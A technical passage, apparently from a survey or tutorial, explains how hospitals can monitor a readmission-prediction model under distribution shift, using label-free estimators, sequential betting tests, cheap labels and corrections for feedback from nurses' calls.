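Among 1,000 old and 1,000 new records from this group, 250 of the old records and 500 of the new ones are for patients over 80. For a patient over 80, h is therefore 500/750, or two-thirds, and the weight is again 2.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the old data contain few patients like the new ones. If only three of the 300 old patients in the group had been over 80, half of the estimate would depend on what happened to those three people. If there had been none, the weight would be undefined. Białek and colleagues reduce the problem of having few similar patients with a method called PAPE. It uses the weights to recalibrate the scores for the new mix, then averages the new patients' recalibrated scores. This helps because a score such as 44% varies less than a single patient's outcome, which is either 0 or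 1.

They compared the methods on US census data, using five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model, which gave 959 combinations of dataset and model after exclusions. They trained the models on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from the next two years. The table shows the average error as a multiple of the measure's sampling error for a batch of that size. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

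| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Average calibrated score | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If performance varied only randomly, assuming no change would give an error of about 0.8. The simple average therefore provides most of the benefit, and PAPE adds a little more. When performance had moved by less than two sampling errors, assuming no change was accurate enough. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software, so an independent comparison would be useful.

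Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the record. During the clinic strike, a third of returning patients and 18.2% of the others were over 80, as before, while over-80s rose to 20.9% of all patients. The new return rate q must therefore satisfy

33.3% × q + 18.2% × (1 − q) = 20.9%

This gives q = 18%. Engineers would weight the patients in the old data who returned by 18/12 and those who didn't by 82/88. Age alone gives an imprecise estimate, because a standard error of 0.4 points in the share of over-80s becomes an error of nearly 3 points in q. The model's scores would usually give a more precise estimate than age. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) also allows a few features to shift along with the labels.

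### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a model's error rate without treating its scores as probabilities. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions and is wrong about 10% of the reference patients. Engineers set a threshold, say 70%, so that the model's confidence in its prediction falls below it for 10% of those patients. If confidence falls below 70% for 14% of next month's patients, the estimated error rate is 14%. The method only matches the number of patients below the threshold to the number of errors, so those patients needn't be the ones the model gets wrong.

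Nothing guarantees that the same threshold will work on new data. But in Garg and colleagues' tests on image and text datasets, average thresholded confidence was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It did much worse on the census data, where its F1 estimates were less accurate than assuming no change, although it was designed to estimate only accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested such methods on thousands or tens of thousands of cases at once, while a monitor may have only hundreds. In their own tests on synthetic data, the simple average often beat more complex methods, but the ranking depended heavily on the test case.

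A single threshold can also hide how the model performs on a rare outcome, because the common outcome makes up most of the count. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests a separate threshold for each class. In one test on small photographs, this cut the method's average error in estimating sensitivity and precision from 17.1 to 8.5 points.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration helps these methods. Guillory and colleagues, who in 2021 estimated accuracy from changes in average confidence, found that the plain average worked better without calibration. Garg and colleagues found that calibration improved nearly every method they tested. Kivimäki and colleagues support calibration because estimation error rose with calibration error in many of their tests.

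### An estimate that stays at 36%

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 flagged patients have heart failure, and the new clinic prevents ten returns for every 100 of them. The number of flagged patients who would return falls by 60, from 360 to 300, so the true rate is now 30%. The patients' records look the same as before, so the scores don't change either:

- The average score is still 36%, with a 95% range of 33% to 39% that excludes the truth.
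- Importance weighting gives every old record a weight of 1, because the mix of patients hasn't changed, and again produces 36%.
- Average thresholded confidence finds the same share of patients below its threshold and reports the same error rate as before.

Adding more patients would narrow the range around the estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of the two-worlds argument. They show that nobody can work out a model's accuracy on new data unless the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions together determine P(Y|X).

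The error matters to the nurses because, if their calls still prevent a fifth of returns, the calls now avoid 60 readmissions a month instead of 72, which is the minimum the group considers worthwhile. Staff would see the problem in the outcomes, because only 24% of flagged patients would return after the calls, below the plan's 26% limit. But if the clinic opened on 1 March, they wouldn't have complete outcomes for that month until the end of April.

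### Looking for models that disagree

Disagreement methods use underspecification by comparing several models that fit the old data equally well. If the models also agree about the new patients, the old data seem to determine the predictions. If they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. In the earlier example, one model relied on earlier stays and the other on medicines, so they would begin to disagree when the admissions form dropped the field for earlier stays.

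Yu and Aizawa (2019) trained two outputs of the same network to differ on unfamiliar data, but the extra training changed the original model's predictions. Detectron (Ginsberg et al., 2023) instead trains additional models to agree with the original on the training data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. Detectron requires the hospital to keep the training records available and to train models during monitoring.

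In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present D3M, which avoids both requirements. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The average over this range gives the prediction that the nurses use. Random draws from it give many alternative sets of predictions.
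2. They take a batch of old patients that the network hasn't seen and draw, say, 100 alternative sets of predictions. For each set, they calculate the share of patients for whom it differs from the model's own predictions, and record the largest share. Repeating this with many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. In production, they calculate the same figure for a batch of new patients. If it is higher than in 95% of the old batches, D3M raises an alert.

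For example, if the largest disagreement is below 14% in 95% of old batches, a new batch with 19% disagreement would trigger an alert. D3M doesn't estimate how many predictions are wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues prove two main results for an idealised version of D3M that searches every model that is accurate enough on the old data. If none of those models disagrees with the deployed model more on new patients than on old ones, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, such as 5%, given enough training data. If the largest possible disagreement is higher on new patients than on old ones, the method detects the change with high probability, given enough training data and enough new patients. If some model disagrees more on new patients but the largest disagreement hasn't risen, the method may do little better than chance, however many patients it uses. The actual D3M samples models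 instead of searching all of them, so the guarantees don't carry over directly.

These results concern disagreement, and the link to actual errors is weaker. Suppose there is no concept drift, the true rule is among the models considered, and the deployed model gets worse. The true rule fits the old data and disagrees with the deployed model more often on new patients, so there is extra disagreement to find. But extra disagreement doesn't prove that the deployed model has got worse, because the alternative model may be the one that is wrong.

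Nguyen and colleagues offer a lemma for the reverse direction, but its condition can't hold. Let κ be a limit on how much the share of any group of patients can change between the old and new data, and let ε be the deployed model's original error rate. The lemma requires disagreement with some alternative model to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). But the patients on whom two models disagree are a group, so their share can't rise by more than κ. The theory also assumes that the record fully determines each outcome, which isn't true of readmissions. An alert from D3M is therefore best read as a sign that the old data don't determine the predictions for the new patients.

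The experiments test whether the alerts are useful anyway. Three of them used new data on which models were already known to do worse: records of heart patients from other hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from other hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alert from 10, 20 and 50 cases, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

| New data | D3M: 10 / 20 / 50 cases | Detectron: 10 / 20 / 50 cases |
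|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% / 25% / 69% | 24% / 57% / 82% |
| Photographs | 40% / 45% / 74% | 37% / 54% / 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% / 93% / 99% | 97% / 100% / 96% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron on the slides and usually somewhat worse elsewhere. Its results also varied widely between training runs. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 points, so a hospital that trained it once could get a much better or much worse monitor than the average suggests. A classifier two-sample test detected 98% of the shifts with 50 heart patients but only 4% with 50 photographs.

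The researchers also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on records from each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alerts, though some other methods raised more. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

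For the hospital group, D3M's main attraction is speed, since 50 discharge records arrive in under four hours. But the group would have to use a neural network with a special last layer, and D3M couldn't detect the effect of the heart-failure clinic because the records look the same.

### Reproducing a shift on old patients

Importance weighting can also fail when the records change but the patients don't, because it treats any change in the records as a change in the patients. If the hospital starts importing records of stays elsewhere, as in the earlier example, reweighting estimates a return rate of 13.9%, although the true rate is still 12%.

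Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes haven't. It pairs each new record with a similar old one and assigns it the old record's outcome. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses this approach and then divides the estimated change in performance among the features.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a model that predicts churn, or which subscribers to a music-streaming service won't renew. They simulated a real drop in listening, a broken link between data tables that set half the users' activity to zero, and both together. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

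| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when that assumption was wrong. Neither method helped when both changes occurred.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two kinds of change separately on old, labelled data. Suppose the hospital's software loses the field for earlier stays in a quarter of records and fills the gap with zeros, while the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 30%. Engineers take last year's records and put zeros in that field for a random quarter of them. They then give each patient over 80 a weight of 1.5 and each younger patient 0.875, using age because the fault hasn't affected it. Finally,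 they run the model on these altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

Engineers can use the same set-up to estimate the benefit of a repair. Suppose 31% of the patients the model flags in the altered records returned, and this rises to 35% when the engineers restore the missing field but keep the new age mix. Repairing the feed would then mean that the nurses' list included about 40 more patients each month who would be likely to return without a call, and the calls would prevent about eight of those returns.

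The method works only for faults that engineers know about and can imitate. The researchers describe six: a missing field, a failed link between tables, an outdated copy of the data, a delay in processing recent events, a changed code list, and a new version of the software that calculates the features. Engineers can often detect these from information the data system already records, such as the age of a copy or whether a link succeeded.

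In the main experiments, the researchers added such faults to 12 public benchmark datasets and to data on churn, taxi trips and loan defaults, all of which already contained differences between populations. When the fault was missing churn data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points when they assumed no change, 6.3 with optimal transport, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with the combined method. On the 12 benchmarks, the combined method's error was 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting.

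The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change was more accurate for F1 on the loan data with missing values. Accounting for the current population reduced the average error in estimates of a repair's value for every reported combination of data, fault and measure.

These results assume that engineers have correctly identified every fault. When the researchers introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the errors were larger. They didn't test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault.

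A 12-week trial on the churn model, with five simulated faults and a label delay of 37 days, illustrates how the method might work in practice. In week 6, the link to the user profile table failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a list of payment codes would have helped the most. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct the units for sums of money, but without an adjustment for the current mix of users, the same test rated that repair as slightly harmful. In week 12, replacing an old copy of the activity data would have lowered the model's F1.

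On average, the combined method estimated performance better than importance weighting did. But in week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, and the estimate didn't show the drop. The simulated faults weren't responsible, and the churn rate had nearly doubled in a week. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. Users may have begun to leave for reasons that their records didn't show, much as the heart-failure clinic changes outcomes without changing the discharge records.

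None of these methods can detect pure concept drift or specification drift without outcomes or information from people. The table compares how they handle other changes. In it, "data faults" means errors in how the hospital records or processes its data.

| Method | Input drift with P(Y\|X) unchanged | Label shift | Concept drift with the same inputs | Data faults | Specification drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
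| Average calibrated score | Yes, if the scores stay calibrated for the new mix | Usually underestimates the change | No | Can mislead | No |
| Importance weighting | Yes, if the old data include enough similar patients | Only with weights based on outcomes | No | Can mislead | No |
| Average thresholded confidence | Often, without a guarantee | Unreliable | No | Sometimes | No |
| D3M | Raises an alert if the models disagree more | Only if the new mix of records causes more disagreement | No | Raises an alert if the models disagree more, but can't identify the fault | No |
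| Counterfactual model testing | Yes, for changes visible in unaffected fields | Only as far as those fields reflect it | No | Yes, for faults that engineers have identified and can imitate | No |

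## Tracking errors as the outcomes arrive

The discharge records contain no sign of the heart-failure clinic, but its effect appears in the outcomes after 30 days, when staff can count how many flagged patients returned. That count varies by chance as new outcomes arrive each day, so staff need a rule for when extra errors justify an alert.

Suppose for now that the nurses haven't started calling, so each outcome shows what happens without a call. A flag is an error if the patient doesn't return. The error rate among flagged patients is 64% at first and rises to 70% when the clinic opens.

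### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff run it once, on a sample whose size they chose beforehand. If they test each week's outcomes separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If they instead test all the outcomes collected so far every week, the chance is lower because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still about one in three in the first year for a two-sided test.

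The test is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs for enough weeks. As outcomes accumulate, the observed error rate gets closer to the true rate, but so does the test's limit. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed rate will eventually cross that limit by chance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checks on yes-or-no observations whose true average was 60%. They calculated an ordinary 90% lower bound at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. Each bound was wrong about 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one had been wrong soon exceeded 10%.

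A team can correct for this by dividing the 5% among all future tests. For example, test number i could use a level of 0.05/2ⁱ, or 0.05 × 6/(π²i²), since either series adds up to 5%. The p-value on the tenth test would then have to be below 0.00005 with the first rule or 0.0003 with the second. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that both rules gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring. But uncorrected tests raise more false alarms, and Singh points out that engineers who get too many start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

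Engineers have used simpler detectors on streams of errors for decades. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart of 1954 adds up the errors above the tolerated rate and signals when the total over any recent stretch passes a limit. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) of 2004 records the lowest error rate so far and signals when the current rate is about three standard deviations above it. ADWIN, from 2007, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs too much from the newer part's. DDM's rule doesn't limit false alarms over a long run, and ADWIN's guarantee against them covers each step separately rather than the whole run.

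### Betting against the error limit

A betting test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff look. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a version that makes few assumptions about how the data change. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above the tolerated rate ε. After each outcome, the software updates the wealth M:

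Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)]

The loss zₜ is 1 if flag number t was an error and 0 if the patient returned. The stake λₜ may depend on earlier outcomes but not on the current one, and it must lie between 0 and 1/ε so that wealth can't become negative.

The null hypothesis, the claim that the bettor bets against, is

H₀: E[zₜ | all outcomes before t] ≤ ε, for every t

With ε at 64%, the null hypothesis is that each new flag has at most a 64% chance of being an error, given everything seen before it. This limit applies to every flag, so if the chance is 60% for the first thousand patients and 66% for the next thousand, the null hypothesis is false even though the average is 63%.

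If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of zₜ − ε is never positive, so no stake can make the bettor's wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then gives the guarantee:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose α is 5% and the bettor stops on reaching 20. Expected wealth starts at 1 and can't rise. If the bettor had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, expected wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1. So the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20 is at most 5%.

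*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to AI agents, to decide after each step whether to abandon a task that is going wrong. The method has to estimate some quantities in the wealth formula, so it sets the alarm level from past runs instead of relying on 1/α.

### How many outcomes the test needs

For the hospital, the best fixed stake is the one that makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest when the true error rate is 70%. The average growth per outcome is

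0.70 × ln(1 + 0.36λ) + 0.30 × ln(1 − 0.64λ)

This is largest when λ = (0.70 − 0.64)/(0.64 × 0.36), or about 0.26. Each error then multiplies wealth by 1.094, and each return multiplies it by 0.833. After 100 outcomes, wealth is 2.2 if 70 were errors and 0.44 if 64 were.

The logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.0080 per outcome and has to grow by ln 20, or 3.0, so the alarm takes about 370 outcomes. The hospital flags that many patients in 11 days and then waits 30 days for the last outcomes, so the alarm comes about six weeks after the clinic opens. The number of outcomes needed varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 300.

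An ordinary test planned for a single check would need about 380 outcomes to detect the same rise 80% of the time. After that many outcomes, the betting test would have raised an alarm in only about two-thirds of cases, because it is designed to allow a check after every outcome.

If the group tolerates a rise of two points, ε becomes 66%, the best stake falls to about 0.18, and the test needs about 820 outcomes. A bigger rise is much easier to detect. If the error rate went from 64% to 76%, the test would need only about 90 outcomes with the best stake.

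In practice, staff don't know the new error rate in advance. If they chose a stake of 0.26 and the error rate rose only to 67%, wealth would not grow on average and the alarm might never go off. Timans and colleagues therefore calculate each stake from the average and variance of earlier losses. The stake is zero when that average is below the limit and increases as the average rises above it.

The order in which staff enter outcomes also matters. Staff know the outcome for a patient who returns on day 3 right away, but they have to wait until day 30 to know that a patient has stayed home. If they entered outcomes as soon as they knew them, the first results after launch would all be returns and the model would look perfect. They should wait the full 30 days for every patient and enter outcomes in order of discharge.

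### Changes that come late

The figure of 370 applies only if wealth is still 1 when the clinic opens. With a fixed stake of 0.26 and an error rate of 64%, wealth typically shrinks to about 1/4,000 over a month's 1,000 outcomes. The bettor then has to win back that loss before the alarm sounds, which takes about 1,400 outcomes. After a year at the same error rate, it would take more than 12,000.

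Varying the stake reduces these losses because the bettor stops betting while errors are low. Timans and colleagues also try calculating the stake from recent outcomes only, which makes the monitor react faster but can raise more false alarms.

The hospital could also start a new test at every outcome and raise an alarm when any test reaches the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this approach, which has a weaker guarantee. The average number of outcomes before a false alarm is at least 1/α. If α is 5%, that is only 20 outcomes, fewer than the number of patients flagged in a day. To keep false alarms down to one a year on average, the hospital would need to raise the wealth limit from 20 to 12,000. Detecting the rise to 70% would then take up to about 1,170 outcomes on average, however long the good period had lasted.

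*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another detector for late changes, which is expected to detect larger rises in error sooner. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends betting to text, including data from a clinical AI scribe (software that drafts consultation notes). Its method limits how often false alarms occur on average, and needed only 30 reference cases to do so in the paper's tests. But it detects changes in the text, which are not necessarily errors.

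### The average error since release

Podkopaev and Ramdas track a different quantity, the running test risk. If Rᵢ is the expected loss on case i, the running risk after t cases is

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t

Their null hypothesis is that this average never exceeds the model's original error rate by more than a stated tolerance. The method has three steps:

1. From labelled reference data, engineers calculate an upper confidence bound for the original error rate.
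2. After each new outcome, software calculates a lower confidence bound for the running risk. These bounds form a confidence sequence, meaning that they are all correct at once with a stated probability.
3. Software raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Betting is one way to build a confidence sequence, and Podkopaev and Ramdas use the version from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Software runs a betting test for every possible error limit and takes the lowest limit not ruled out. This method requires the expected loss to be the same for every case. When the expected loss changes over time, they use a different bound, which requires only independent cases and losses within a fixed range.

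Estimating the original error rate makes the test less sensitive. Suppose the hospital has outcomes for 1,000 flagged patients from before release, of which 64% are errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound, adds a margin of 4.3 points to that rate if the group assigns half of its allowed 5% false-alarm probability to this step. With a two-point tolerance, the lower bound on the running risk would have to pass 70.3%, so a rise to 70% would almost never raise an alarm. With 12,000 reference patients, the margin falls to 1.2 points. The betting test in the earlier calculation doesn't need this margin because it uses 64% as an agreed limit, not an estimate.

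An average taken since release also reacts slowly to a late change. If the risk were 64% over six good months, with 6,000 patients flagged, and then rose to 70%, the running risk would take another three months to rise by two points. The hospital could restart the average every quarter, but it would then have to split its false-alarm budget among the restarts.

This method has the advantage of not raising alarms over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The method raised no alarm on clean images, and of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful. In a similar test on photographs, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm.

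Timans and colleagues compared their betting test with a plain running average of the losses, without a confidence bound. They used satellite images of changing land use and records from a naval turbine as it wore out. The plain average raised alarms too early. On the satellite images, the betting test was the fastest to raise an alarm among the methods that limited false alarms.

The method also monitors many decision thresholds at once. The hospital could use it to find out whether a list of 500 patients still meets the error limit when a list of 1,000 doesn't. But the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover the choice of threshold if staff keep switching to whichever looks best.

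The best measure to track depends on what staff do with the predictions. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit models that checks how strongly defaults rise with predicted risk and ignores the overall number of defaults each month. During the clinic strike, when every patient's odds of return rose by the same factor, such a monitor would not have raised an alarm. That would suit the nurses' list, which depends only on the order of the scores.

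### Adding cheap labels

Some outcomes cost money to find. Suppose the group's records miss patients who return to other hospitals, and a clerk has to contact those hospitals to find them. If the records show that 26% of flagged patients returned when 36% actually did, the error rate among flagged patients appears to be 74% instead of 64%.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many cheap ones, which they call synthetic labels. In their work a second model usually supplies the synthetic labels, but the hospital could use its own records. The estimate is

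error rate = η × (synthetic rate, unchecked cases) + (true rate, checked cases) − η × (synthetic rate, checked cases)

Here η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose the clerk checks 100 of the 1,000 patients at random. According to the records, the error rate is 75% among the checked patients and 74% among the other 900. The true rate among the checked patients is 65%. With η = 1, the estimate is 74% + 65% − 75%, or 64%. The faults in the synthetic labels cancel on average, because random selection makes the checked and unchecked patients alike. The standard error is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.8 points for an estimate that uses only the 100 checked patients.

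Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the running risk. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the synthetic labels are poor, as long as each step has at least one true label and the software chooses η using only earlier data. Poor synthetic labels make the estimate less precise, and the software then lowers η.

The new method raised alarms modestly sooner than a monitor that used true labels alone. With one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, an image classifier's running risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels didn't raise an alarm. For a language model answering questions, the running risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only true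 labels at about step 530. The alarm came sooner when the labelling model was more accurate. By default, the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many hospitals would accept. Allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

### Choosing which cases to label

The group's records already show that 260 of the flagged patients returned, so the clerk needs to check only the other 740. Drawing the 100 checks from those 740, instead of from all the flagged patients, lowers the standard error from 3.3 points to about 2.8. Dividing the checks among patients with high, medium and low scores would help very little, because outcomes are almost equally uncertain at all three levels.

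If some patients are more likely to be checked than others, the estimate has to weight them differently. If the clerk checks half of one ward's patients and a tenth of another's, each checked patient counts as 2 in the first ward and as 10 in the second. This works only if every patient with an unknown outcome has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. If wards choose which cases to report, nobody knows those chances, so weighting can't correct the result.

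Staff can also vary the number of checks over time. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists earlier methods that screen unlabelled data and use labels only to confirm a suspected change, or that use signs of drift to decide how many cases to label. These methods save money when drift shows in the inputs. But the clinic's opening doesn't change the discharge records, so a hospital relying on them might never request the labels that would reveal the drift. It should therefore check a minimum number of random cases every month, whatever the inputs look like.

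Choosing each case based on earlier results can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, avoids this problem by providing the same kind of guarantee as the betting test. It obtains true labels for selected cases and uses predicted losses for the rest. Its conclusions about new cases assume that all the data come from one unchanging distribution, so it is better suited to checking a single period than to tracking drift.

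### Separating new patients from new outcomes

An increase in errors doesn't show whether the patients have changed or similar patients now have different outcomes. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use two betting tests to tell these apart:

1. For each new case, software measures how far the prediction was from the outcome and ranks that error among the errors on reference cases. The rank gives a p-value. If nothing has changed, all p-values are equally likely, and the first bettor bets that they aren't.
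2. A second bettor does the same with the inputs alone, by measuring how unusual each record is.
3. When the second bettor's wealth passes a limit, software starts to reweight the reference cases to match the new inputs. The first test can then allow for a mild covariate shift.

If both tests raise an alarm, WATCH attributes the errors to an input shift too extreme for reweighting. If only the first does, WATCH reports concept drift, as it should when the clinic opens.

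The null hypothesis of the reweighted test is that P(Y|X) hasn't changed and that the weights are correct, so badly estimated weights can also cause an alarm. The diagnosis can also be wrong. If the group took over the hospital in the retirement town in the month the clinic opened, both tests might raise an alarm, and staff would blame the older patients for errors that the clinic had caused. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem after publication because it lacked a condition on how new cases may depend on the order of earlier ones. The covariate-shift test meets that condition.

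In one of their experiments, cases that were easy for the model abruptly became more common after the 500th case in a medical-spending dataset. The ordinary version of the test raised needless alarms, while WATCH didn't. They also simulated concept drift in three datasets and counted the cases before an alarm. The first two columns of results are for tests with at most a 1% chance of any false alarm. The last two are for tests that allow an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases.

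| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast without restarts, but its lead was much smaller with them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test responds only when errors increase, while WATCH can respond to any change in the pattern of errors, including an improvement. A hospital that wants alerts only about harm would have to check after each WATCH alarm whether errors had increased.

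### When the calls change the outcomes

Now suppose the nurses start calling flagged patients and prevent a fifth of their readmissions. The observed readmission rate among these patients falls from 36% to 28.8%, so the apparent error rate rises from 64% to 71.2%, although the model is as accurate as before. The apparent error rate would rise further if the calls prevented more readmissions. The betting test with a 64% limit would raise an alarm after about 265 outcomes, sooner than it would for the clinic.

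Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that ignoring such effects can increase false alarms, and they use simulations to study how too much trust in a model may delay the detection of real faults. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examine a case much like the hospital's, in which a model predicts 30-day readmissions and doctors may book a follow-up appointment. They also describe distortions in the other direction. For example, an emergency doctor who knows that a patient was flagged might be more willing to readmit them, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

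The simplest remedy is to compare the observed rate with 28.8% instead of 36%. If the clinic opened, the observed rate would fall to 24%, and the test would need about 510 outcomes to detect the fall. But the observed rate depends on both the list and the calls, so an improvement in the calls could raise the same alarm.

Staff could instead undo the effect of the calls by dividing the observed rate by 0.8, which gives 28.8%/0.8 = 36%. This works only while the calls prevent a fifth of returns. If the calls came to prevent only a tenth, the observed rate would be 32.4% and the corrected figure would be 40.5%, so the model would seem to have improved because the calls had become less effective.

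A more thorough version uses a model to predict each patient's risk both with and without a call. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) develops such models for patients who make repeated visits and have several possible treatments. The approach assumes that researchers already know which factors cause which. Researchers also can't use the outcomes of patients who were called to check the predictions of those patients' risk without a call.

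The group could avoid the problem by using outcomes from flagged patients whom nobody called. If it left a random 10% uncalled, it would get 100 outcomes a month and need nearly four months to collect the 370 required for the test. Using patients whom the nurses happened to miss would be quicker but unreliable. In the earlier example where the sickest patients were hardest to reach, more than 70% of the missed patients would return, compared with 36% of the whole list.

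Feng and colleagues set out two conditions under which statistical weighting can correct for such differences. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated, and the records must include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The hospital does not meet the first condition because its nurses try to call everyone on the list. Nobody can verify the second condition from the data.

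Feng and colleagues also test whether the model is overconfident about the treatment each patient actually received. The hospital would compare the outcomes of the patients it called with their predicted risk after a call. This test needs no weighting, so it doesn't require the first condition, but it still requires the second. It can't show whether the 36% is still right, and it may raise an alarm because of a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

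They compared these options in 12 simulated settings with a sudden fault. The unadjusted monitor was the fastest when the fault affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other settings. It was fast in the first case partly because the model already looked worse as soon as doctors began acting on it. Of the adjusted monitors, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the fault. Randomising the follow-up appointments helped when the fault affected patients who had an appointment, and slowed detection when it affected those who didn't. Every setting contained a real fault, so the comparison doesn't show how often each monitor would raise a false alarm.

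The hospital can also estimate the effect of the calls by comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off for the nurses' list. The 1,000th and 1,001st patients have almost the same risk, but only the 1,000th gets a call. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. If 24% of patients just below the cut-off return and 19.2% of those just above it do, the calls prevent a fifth of returns near the cut-off. With 100 patients on each side every month, the hospital would need about a year of data to distinguish that difference from chance.

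*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) adapts this design to models that change over time. If the hospital retrains its model on earlier patients' outcomes, those outcomes influence who gets a call later. This breaks the usual assumption that patients don't affect one another. The method corrects for this by comparing patients who would have had similar scores under every version of the model. It also requires that nobody can adjust a patient's record to get them onto the list. The result applies only near the cut-off, so the calls might work better or worse for patients at the top of the list.

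## Detecting that the task is wrongly specified

The nurses' calls can become much less effective while the model does its stated task as well as ever. Suppose that at the model's release, half of the 360 flagged patients who would return each month had a problem that a nurse could sort out by phone, such as confusion over medicines. The calls prevented 40% of those 180 returns and none of the others, which gives the usual 72, or 20% of all 360. Two years later, only 108 of the 360 have such a problem, and the rest have illnesses that a phone call can't change. The calls still prevent 40% of the returns they can affect, but that is now 43 a month, or 12% of the total.

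This is well short of the group's minimum of 60, yet every measure of the model looks normal. If the discharge records don't show why a patient is likely to return, there is no input drift to detect. Without a call, 36% of the flagged patients would still return, so the model's accuracy and calibration haven't changed. The return rate after the calls rises from 28.8% to 31.7%, but the monitoring plan calls for an alert only above 32%. Chance would push the rate above 32% in about two months out of five. Even then, staff might mistake the rise for an improvement in the model.

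The cause is a fault that the hospital's label has had from the start, which is that it counts all readmissions, not only avoidable ones. *Effective hospital readmission prediction models using machine-learned features* cites estimates that from 10% to 60% of readmissions are avoidable. The fault did less harm when half of the hospital's readmissions were avoidable. To find this fault, staff need information about the goal itself.

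### Comparing the proxy with the goal

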